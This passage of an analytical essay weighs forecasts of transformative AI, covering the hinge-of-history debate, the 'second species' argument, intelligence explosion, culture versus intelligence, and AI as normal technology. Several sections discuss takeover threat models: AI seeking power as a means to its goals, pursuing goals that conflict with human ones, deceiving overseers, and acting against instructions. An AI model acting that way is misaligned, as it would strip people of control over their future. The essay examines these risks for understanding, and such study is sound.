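AI research dates only from 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever put into the problem. Thousands of years of failure would be a good reason not to expect success in the next few decades, but the failures so far are weak evidence of whether the problem is easy or hard. In a report for Open Philanthropy that relied almost entirely on this kind of information, Tom Davidson estimated a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would arrive by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate was higher, but not so much higher that it would need extraordinary evidence.

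Karnofsky addresses two other objections. The first is that enthusiasts have always said AI was close. He accepts that researchers were too optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but says the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks. The second is that if AI were about to transform the economy, growth should already be rising, and in 2021 it wasn't. He thought this objection was reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of forecasts that the transformation would come by 2036.

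Karnofsky's most general argument is less convincing. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. But a rule that is wrong in one century out of 100,000 is a very good rule. He does limit his argument to cases where the evidence isn't overwhelming. Even so, it works only against someone who won't look at the evidence, not against someone who looks but starts from a low prior, the probability assigned before considering that evidence.

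### Two claims, not one

In 2021 Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it did arrive, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilization across the galaxy.

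If both of those are at their minimum, the chance that this is the most important century in his full sense is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 17%. So someone could fully accept his AI forecast and still think it quite likely that some other century matters more. AI could transform the economy as thoroughly as steam and electricity did but leave people in charge, or it could displace them and then fail to produce anything that lasts. Progress in AI research is also direct evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could fix the values of a civilization for a billion years.

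The difference may matter less in practice than it seems. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century might justify much of the same work, although he wasn't sure.

### MacAskill's objection

The most serious challenge came from William MacAskill, who shares many of Karnofsky's concerns about the far future. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), he argues that the philosopher Derek Parfit was probably wrong to write that "we live during the hinge of history".

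He defines how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years, so an altruist who cares mainly about the distant future has a good reason to save and let later people spend it. The main reason to spend now would be that the present offers unusually good opportunities.

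MacAskill then asks what someone should believe before looking at any evidence about the present. He uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about as likely as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

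To raise their estimate of the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, a person would need evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. That ratio is around 3 for a medical trial whose result is just statistically significant, and statisticians may call a ratio of 100 decisive. MacAskill doesn't see how informal arguments about future technology could provide so much stronger evidence than that.

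People often rightly believe very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, and nobody doubts the order they see when the dealer lays the cards out. But if the cards came out in perfect order, anyone would suspect that the dealer hadn't shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in the same way, because a mistake by the people who believe it is a much likelier explanation for why it seems true. The Chinese statesman Li Si made the same kind of mistake over two thousand years ago, when he told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unite the country was the one moment in ten thousand ages.

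MacAskill's 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the argument, illustrates this with numbers. If people in one century out of a hundred would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the most influential time, then having such evidence can raise the odds by a factor of 100 at most, from a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill put his own probability between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt "very made-up".

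He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on priors. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, approved of torture, and knew nothing of most of the risks that could end civilization. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the far future directly. People in later centuries will probably know much more than we do, so by the same reasoning we should pass our money on to them.

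### Priors that favour early times

In a comment on the 2019 post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that no evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, but argued that the prior was wrong because it gave every century the same chance of being decisive. He reasoned that some events, such as human extinction or the lock-in of a set of values, can happen only once, and nobody later gets to decide the matter again. Early centuries are therefore more likely to be decisive than late ones, so the prior should fall over time.

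Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule applies to an event that has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the event hasn't happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Homo sapiens has been around for about 2,000 centuries without a lock-in, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred a slightly different prior that halves this to 1 in 4,000. But he thought it made more sense to count people than years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred prior.

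MacAskill wasn't persuaded. He pointed out that under Laplace's rule the first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person of all time, even if they knew that billions more were coming. With exactly three people, the rule also gives only a 3/4 chance that one of them is the most influential, although one of them has to be. Ord answered that he meant the rule for events that rule out later ones, and wouldn't use it for qualities such as strength when the total number of people is known. He also thought MacAskill's approach led to an implausible conclusion, that there was almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in over the next century.

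MacAskill's objection to the starting date is harder to answer. Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 100 if the count begins with farming, about 100 centuries ago, and around 1 in 4 if it begins with the industrial revolution. Ord suggested starting from a judgment about how long each kind of event would take to have an even chance of happening, but the result then depends mostly on that judgment. His 5% is best read as showing that a reasonable-looking prior can give an answer thousands of times higher than MacAskill's, but it isn't a good estimate in its own right.

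Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, found a different problem. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that civilization survives and becomes enormous, but Parfit's point was that it might not survive. If the size of the future population is uncertain, the self-sampling assumption requires calculating the chance of being among the most influential people for each possible size and then averaging those chances, rather than dividing by the average size. In symbols, this means using E(1/N) rather than 1/E(N). If there is a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last, that possibility alone makes the prior chance of being among the million most influential people at least 1 in 77,000, which is over ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

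Mogensen's correction is sound, but it supports Parfit's claim more than Karnofsky's. The higher figure comes entirely from the case in which nearly everyone who will ever live has already been born. Karnofsky's full claim requires a vast civilization to follow, so MacAskill's assumption of an enormous future is fair there. Mogensen also questioned the argument from 1600, because a rising trend is no reason to save if people get better at investing for the future at the same rate as they get better at spending.

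MacAskill concedes a point that settles much of the dispute. He accepts that we live very early, on a single planet, during a burst of growth that can't last, and says the most influential people "may well live within the next few thousand years". If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, he says, then there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 for each. Karnofsky reached 1 in 1,000 in a different way, and Ord got 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000 when he counted centuries. Another commenter, who averaged over several simple patterns, suggested about 2% for the next ten centuries together, or 1 in 500 each. These people are answering slightly different questions, and their estimates still range widely, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 4,000, but all of them are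 far higher than one in a million trillion.

Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to Karnofsky's 17% requires evidence about 200 times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong. Evidence that strong isn't unusual for things people can observe. An AI system that did most of a scientist's job would easily overturn a low prior on automated science arriving this century. It would support the claim about lock-in much less, because nobody can watch a civilization keep its values for a billion years. So MacAskill's objection fails as a reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI, but it is still a fairly strong objection to the larger claim that this century decides everything.

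Both men have since come closer to treating the matter as urgent. By August 2025, Karnofsky was a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025). In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could, but he still puts the odds of things going well at roughly even. He also describes AI's arrival as "maybe humanity's most important event ever".

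MacAskill has moved further. 80,000 Hours headed one part of its 2025 interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse.

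## The rise of Homo sapiens as the precedent

People ran the world both before and after the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Some writers on AI therefore look further back, to the appearance of Homo sapiens, which came to run the world because it could plan, talk and invent in ways no other animal could. If AI is an event of that kind, the rate of economic growth matters less than who or what will make the decisions.

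### From Good to the "second species"

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might come to surpass humans, though he did not compare this to the rise of Homo sapiens. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky's quotation omits this condition, but the full sentence is on Bookmate. Good still favoured building the machine, and in a line quoted on organism.earth he says that human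 survival depends on building one early.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the coming change would be "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". In the abstract, which appears under the fuller title *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. His date of 2023 was too early, though it no longer looks absurdly early.

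Later writers narrowed the precedent from human life in general to humans and gorillas. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and suggested that our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", as Russell puts it in a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Mountain gorillas are an example. According to Information Matters, people had almost wiped them out in the 1980s but then decided to save them, and they now number around 1,000.

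In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell also compares superhuman AI to the arrival of aliens. He describes asking an audience how humanity would react to a message from a superior civilization that planned to arrive in thirty to fifty years. He expected pandemonium, and thought the response to superhuman AI had been underwhelming. But he added that people have some say over AI and would have none over aliens. This is a large difference, and it applies to the gorilla comparison too, because gorillas had no say over the rise of humans.

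The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the idea its other common name, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He worried that humans might become only the second most powerful species on Earth and lose the ability to shape their own future.

### The argument in steps

In its simple form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and gorillas, and those apes don't decide what happens to humans.
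2. Humans have this power because of their cognitive abilities, since they are physically weaker than the other apes.
3. People may build AI that exceeds humans in the same abilities by a similar margin or more.
4. So the power to decide what happens to humans may pass to AI.

Few people dispute the first premise. The third is a forecast, but human brains are clearly not the best that physics allows. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, repeats figures from Bostrom. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles, about ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second, about a million times slower than light in a cable. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A chip does far less in one cycle than a brain does in one thought, so we can't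 infer much from these ratios about how fast an AI would think, but they make it hard to believe that human ability is near the limit of what is possible.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. If more intelligence always brought more control, chimpanzees should have had at least some of the power over mice that we have over chimpanzees. Humans seem instead to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees didn't, so anyone who uses the precedent needs a reason to think there is another threshold above us.

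The premises also don't establish the conclusion. Gorillas are at our mercy partly because humans want things, such as farmland, that conflict with what gorillas need. A machine could be far more capable than any human without having goals that conflict with ours. Ngo's full version of the argument fills this gap with two claims about AI. He argues that developers will build autonomous agents that pursue large, long-term goals, because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour. He also expects those goals to conflict with ours by default, because human wishes are complicated and developers have poor tools for shaping an AI's goals. The history of apes can't support either claim, because it contains no case of one species training another to be smarter than itself.

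In a later essay, Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that artificial general intelligence would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, that this is scary. He calls the argument very far from airtight, but he likes it as an aid to intuition and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. That role seems about right to me, because the argument makes people take the question seriously, but we need other arguments to answer the question.

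### What Yudkowsky infers from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky uses the same history to investigate how much extra ability comes from a given improvement in a mind, because that largely determines whether Good's intelligence explosion would happen.

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The two have a broadly similar plan, and ordinary natural selection produced both, but only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks most of the change was in the brain's algorithms, meaning the way it processes information, rather than in its size. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, fourfold had been enough to make a human, it would probably have taken much less than five million years.

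Still, the modest increase in brain size rules out the claim, made by some people, that each steady gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. If that were true, the evolution of Homo sapiens should have required brains a hundred times larger. As far as anyone can tell, the mathematician John von Neumann also didn't need a brain twice the usual size to be several times as productive as an average scientist.

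Yudkowsky's subtler argument is about energy. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's supply. A mutation might let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use to the animal, or if extra neurons added little thinking, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms must have made a larger brain worth more than before, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. He concludes that extra thinking and extra neurons still brought substantial returns during that period.

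He then notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He would expect such a slowdown if each improvement were much harder than the last. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout. He reasons that if such a crude process made steady progress, researchers who could improve their own minds should do far better.

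A small model shows what this reasoning needs. Let P be the total effort that has gone into improving a mind, and let its intelligence be P^a. Under natural selection, effort arrives at a steady rate from outside. If the mind does the improving itself, effort arrives in proportion to its intelligence, so P has a growth rate of

c × P^(a − 1),

where c is a constant. This is the same form as the equation for economic growth, s × y^B, with a − 1 in place of B, so growth is superexponential if a is above 1 and exponential if a is exactly 1. If a is one half, intelligence rises by the same amount each year and nothing explodes. Yudkowsky thinks the fossil record fits a value of 1 or somewhat more.

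I doubt that fossils can settle it, because nobody has a scale of intelligence that could show whether *Homo erectus* was halfway to us. Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, and if so, an even pace of improvement would point to a value of *a* below 1. He also acknowledges a selection effect. Nobody is around to notice the planets where intelligence proved too hard to evolve, so our history may make evolving intelligence look easier than it is. We can still make the weaker claim that returns hadn't collapsed by the time evolution reached humans. That is enough to challenge anyone who is sure that minds can't get much better than ours, but it doesn't show that an AI would pull far ahead in months.

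Some parts of his scenario have also held up less well than others. In 2013 he gave protein structure prediction as an example of what an AI might manage after it had exhausted the easy ways of improving itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that couldn't redesign itself, largely solved that problem in 2020.

The comparison explains why Yudkowsky was unimpressed by Hanson's growth modes. As with Engelbart's tools, people could not use the returns from farming or science to improve their brains. In his view, the record of economic growth shows what happens when minds stay the same, and AI would change the minds themselves.

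### Intelligence or culture

In many places, an adult human dropped into a forest without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee. Carlsmith makes this point and cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* attributes human dominance to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that each generation learns from the last and adds to. On this account, no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic, let alone build a nuclear reactor, and people can do these things because they learn what others have worked out.

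For more than nine-tenths of the time that Homo sapiens has existed, there were at most a few million people, living by hunting and gathering. That long delay is hard to explain if better brains were enough to take over the planet. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the opposite lesson from the same fact. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they note that the machinery of the brain stayed basically the same while engineering advanced enormously, and ask what will happen once the machinery improves too.

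Culture can also explain how a small difference between species had such a large effect. Suppose each person who knows a skill passes it on to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After ten generations only 35% as many people know it, and eventually it is lost. If the average is 1.1, 2.6 times as many people know it after ten generations. A species can therefore accumulate skills if its average is slightly above 1, but keeps reinventing the same few if it is slightly below. A modest improvement in memory, imitation or speech might be enough to raise the average above 1.

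The line may not have been far from where chimpanzees are now. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's case that wild chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture. Groups differ in how they crack nuts, extract honey and fish for termites, apparently because they have added local techniques to a shared repertoire. The evidence is indirect, since nobody watched the techniques build up. In the experiments in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees first learned a laborious way to get a token out of a puzzle box and then saw another chimpanzee use a better one. Only a small minority switched while the old way still worked. When the experimenters made the old way much less efficient, most of those who had watched a skilled animal switched, and most of them could later combine the steps they had learned.

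If this account is right, the rise of humans may be a poor guide to AI, partly because the gain may be available only once. A species can't start accumulating knowledge a second time, and the first human-level AI will join a civilization that already accumulates it. Hanson, who also gives culture most of the credit, sees little reason to expect a comparable leap from a slightly better mind.

The other reason comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for having offspring, which depended on quite different skills from doing science or building technology. It is therefore unsurprising if a few simple changes made them vastly better at technology. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. If a simple change would help a lot, somebody has probably looked for it already, so Christiano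 expects AI to improve in a series of smaller steps.

I think this is the best objection to using human evolution as evidence for a sudden leap. It depends on developers being able to measure the abilities that matter, and they may be optimising for a test score while missing something more important. The objection is also much more about how suddenly AI improves than how far. AI could improve step by step over twenty years and leave humans just as far behind as a sudden leap would.

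Yudkowsky considers the cultural argument that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the credit that goes to numbers and language can't also go to the individual brain. He first replies that the causes work jointly. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also asks why printing seems to have brought larger gains than writing if the only threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge at all.

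His main answer is that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People can't copy a skill into someone else's head, rewrite their own brains or add more neurons when a problem is hard. He is willing to believe that humans crossed some qualitative thresholds, but not that such a young species is 99% of the way over them, or that no others lie ahead. He concedes that going from no accumulation to 1% might still bring most of the benefit, so that going from 1% to 99% would add comparatively little. We can't find out whether this is so by observing humans and chimpanzees, because both species are at the low end of the range.

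### Children against apes

Psychologists can at least test what young children do better than other apes before schooling has had much effect. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on all kinds of tasks. If humans are specialised for culture, the children should have matched the apes at reasoning about objects and beaten them at learning from others, communicating and reading intentions.

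The children came from a German city and were two and a half years old. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. Testing each participant took three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks, participants had to follow a reward as the experimenter moved it, compare quantities or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

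| Group | Number tested | Age | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | 2.5 years | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 3 to 21 years | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 3 to 10 years | about 59% | 33–36% |

The pattern is close to what the cultural hypothesis predicts. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and adding quantities together, but the children did better than both ape species at five of the six social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues warn that the comparison between groups matters more than the percentages, because a participant could get some tasks right a third or half of the time by guessing.

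But there are at least three reasons not to rely on the study too heavily. First, a human ran every session, so the children were reading and copying a member of their own species while the apes were dealing with a member of another. Second, the children were toddlers, while many of the chimpanzees were adults. Third, adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at reasoning about physical objects, and the study can't show how much of that advantage comes from culture and how much from brain growth after age two and a half.

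The other reason came from a study of monkeys. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable with those of the apes. Monkeys have much smaller brains than chimpanzees. Either brain size matters very little for this kind of reasoning, or the tasks are too easy to reveal differences that matter elsewhere. If the tasks are too easy, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that they have the same general intelligence.

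Some evidence suggests that the two accounts are less opposed than they sound. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild and have had more chances to learn from each other. They were also better at solving problems on their own. Selection for social learning may therefore raise individual intelligence as well, and human brains and human culture probably grew together. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of them made the difference.

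### An AI with a better culture

AI could still be impressive even if culture fully explains the rise of Homo sapiens. A human expert needs twenty or thirty years of upbringing and training, and most of what that expert knows is lost at death. The owner of an AI system can copy it with everything it has learned, as in Karnofsky's duplicator. Ngo lists copying, learning from one another and research on their own improvement among the ways a group of AIs might come to exceed humans. If humans succeeded because they shared knowledge, AI looks like their natural successor, since it can share knowledge far more easily.

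Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess match to illustrate how badly humans share skills. More than 50,000 people played against Garry Kasparov over the internet. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov beat them in 62 moves. A team of AIs could have copied its best member's skills into all the others. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the example considerably.

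Culture still changes what we can predict from the precedent. If ability lies in a shared body of knowledge, AIs would draw on the same one as everyone else, and a large population of them would matter more than one brilliant machine. Rival firms, governments and ordinary users could also benefit more easily from the same discoveries. This favours Hanson's expectation of a broad change over Yudkowsky's of a single system overtaking the world. It is less reassuring about who ends up in control, because chimpanzees also lost out to a population of humans rather than to a single one.

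Accumulating knowledge also requires making discoveries, not only copying what is already known. Many discoveries depend on telescopes, clinical trials or factories, which don't run faster when researchers think faster. Yudkowsky accepts that this could hold an AI back for a time. But he points out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the bottleneck in most fields, though not in astronomy or particle physics, where every minute of equipment time is booked.

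### Where AI differs from a new species

Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose what AI systems learn from, test them, discard the ones they dislike and decide where to use them. Carlsmith considers this the most important difference, and I agree. If chimpanzees had bred early humans for friendliness over thousands of generations, and got rid of any that frightened them, we would expect the outcome to have been at least somewhat different.

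On that view, the closer biological comparison might be the domestication of dogs, where people selected for obedience and largely got it. But nobody has ever bred an animal more intelligent than the breeder, and a dog would have little idea how to deceive its owner about its temperament.

The strongest reply is that selecting something for a purpose doesn't make it share that purpose. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people use contraception. Von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of the top of the range of human intelligence, had only one child. For this reason, Carlsmith calls the analogy between evolution and current AI training methods "somewhat sobering".

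In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more until it performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system has come to pursue. This weakens the claim that AI is designed and humans weren't, but a difference remains. Developers can test a system in millions of situations before release and retrain it when it misbehaves, whereas evolution involved no advance testing. Whether testing and retraining are enough depends on how particular systems behave, including the cases in which AI agents have acted against their instructions.

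AI systems also learn from human writing, so they begin with our languages, our science and a detailed picture of what people value. No animal got these from us. This makes AI systems less alien than the word "species" suggests, and easier to talk to and instruct. A 2024 column in the Taipei Times predicts that this familiarity will be temporary, since an AI that moved beyond the human patterns in its training could use our language and symbols to build its own culture. An AI could also know what people value without caring about it, and use that knowledge against them, as a fraudster does.

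Finally, AI systems don't reproduce. Animals compete for food and territory because those that didn't left fewer descendants, and a program has no such ancestry. The science writer Michael Shermer similarly objects that prophecies of doom confuse human nature with computer nature, since computers have no emotions. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which can kill people without feeling aggressive. Carlsmith argues more generally that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable planner might seek power without any instinct for it. Such a planner would differ from the contamination after a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Shermer's point removes instinct as a reason to expect conflict between humans and AI, but an AI might still seek power as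 a means to its other goals.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book describes AIs as in effect a new species with its own goals, and places them in a series of world-changing events. Life changed the Earth quickly by the standards of geology, humans by the standards of evolution, and industry by the standards of earlier history. Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to be fast by our standards. The series is suggestive, but they chose these cases because each one changed the world, and "fast by our standards" could mean two years or forty. Others go further and use the fate of other species as a base rate for human extinction, which relies even more on the comparison.

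The supplement then makes a much stronger claim, that believing in a "normal" future seems to require believing that machines will never surpass human intelligence. Nothing in the history of apes implies this. Someone could expect machines to outperform people at most intellectual work and still think that people will own them, direct them and take decades to put them to use. People who compare AI to electricity hold roughly this view.

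## AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject the view, which they find in both utopian and dystopian forecasts, that it is something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

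Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat AI, as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They expect its effects on the economy and society to be transformative but to take decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their best-known critics accept the description but reject the prediction.

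A normal technology can still do a lot of harm. Thompson notes that railways, oil and telephones brought bubbles or monopolies, and that American meatpacking and coal mining were dangerously chaotic until regulators caught up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that powerful technologies tend to have unforeseen social effects. AI companions and "AI psychosis" had already surprised most observers. They say they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but that title wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against.

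### Why each stage has its own speed

In slides for a World Bank talk on the essay, Narayanan divides AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own measure of progress and its own limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
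| Innovation, or building products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable system may be unreliable, and some lessons come only from use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

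The law journal Jotwell gives a legal example. Training the next language model is invention, and using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation. Persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion, a term that here covers the last two stages.

The AI Futures Project quotes many of the essay's examples in a critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On invention, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades and have now spent most of a decade on a single design, the transformer. They also cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers.

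"AI as Normal Technology" describes a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The paper also compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which learned chess within hours by playing against itself. The cars had to learn on real roads, where developers could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed, and the process took over two decades.

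The later stages depend even less on the quality of the AI. Users have to change their habits, which happens slowly but fairly predictably. Institutional reform is less predictable because many people have to agree. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

A made-up timetable shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than others about rapid progress in the laboratory. Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years. If AI made invention instant, the total would fall from 30 years to 28. If it also made product development ten times faster, the total would still be over 25 years. This is only a rough picture, because real stages overlap and feed back into each other. AI would have to speed up adaptation too for the whole process to take only a few years, and the two sides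 disagree about whether it could.

### From the electric motor to the new factory

*AI as Normal Technology* uses the electrification of factories as its main historical example. Inventors had working electric motors in the 1880s, but factories did not get large productivity gains from electrification until the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Longer shafts lost more power to friction, so factories had to be compact. According to the World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019), owners arranged machines to suit the transmission of power rather than the flow of work, and moving anything was cumbersome. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which saved little.

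Motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1900 and about half by 1920, when the gains were only beginning to show, according to You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition*. To get those gains, owners had to be willing to redesign the whole business. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts that had driven the machines. A factory could then be a bright, single-floor building with the machines in the order the work required, and managers could rearrange them when demand changed.

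The economic historian Paul David pointed out this delay in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. According to a summary of his paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, although the faster growth lasted only about a decade. The comparison with electricity had therefore worked fairly well for computers before anyone applied it to AI.

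Some of the delay was specific to electricity. Utilities had to build power stations and string wires, and owners were reluctant to abandon factories that still worked. AI reaches its users through computers and networks they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has removed one obstacle and probably sped up diffusion slightly, but they think it mostly makes the spread of AI *feel* faster. People got online gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved, whereas everyone gets a new AI model on the same day and has to decide whether to use it.

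They also think AI may spread more slowly than its abilities suggest, because earlier waves of technology have already sped up much of what software can speed up, and the remaining bottlenecks are often regulation or other outside constraints.

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't draw up plans for a better factory, an AI system can help a firm work out how to reorganise around AI. So electrification is good evidence that there will be a lag, but much weaker evidence that the lag will last forty years.

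### What economists expect

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, reached a more cautious forecast without using historical precedents. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). It uses the standard economic result that the gain roughly equals the share of the economy where costs fall multiplied by the average fall in costs there.

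Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect tasks accounting for about 20% of the American economy, and that it would be profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments suggested labour savings of about 27% on such tasks. Since labour is only a little over half of costs, total costs would fall by about 14.4%. The gain over the decade is then

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

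In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He lowers this to about 0.53% because the experiments behind the estimate covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI would probably reduce costs less on harder ones. Even the higher figure adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

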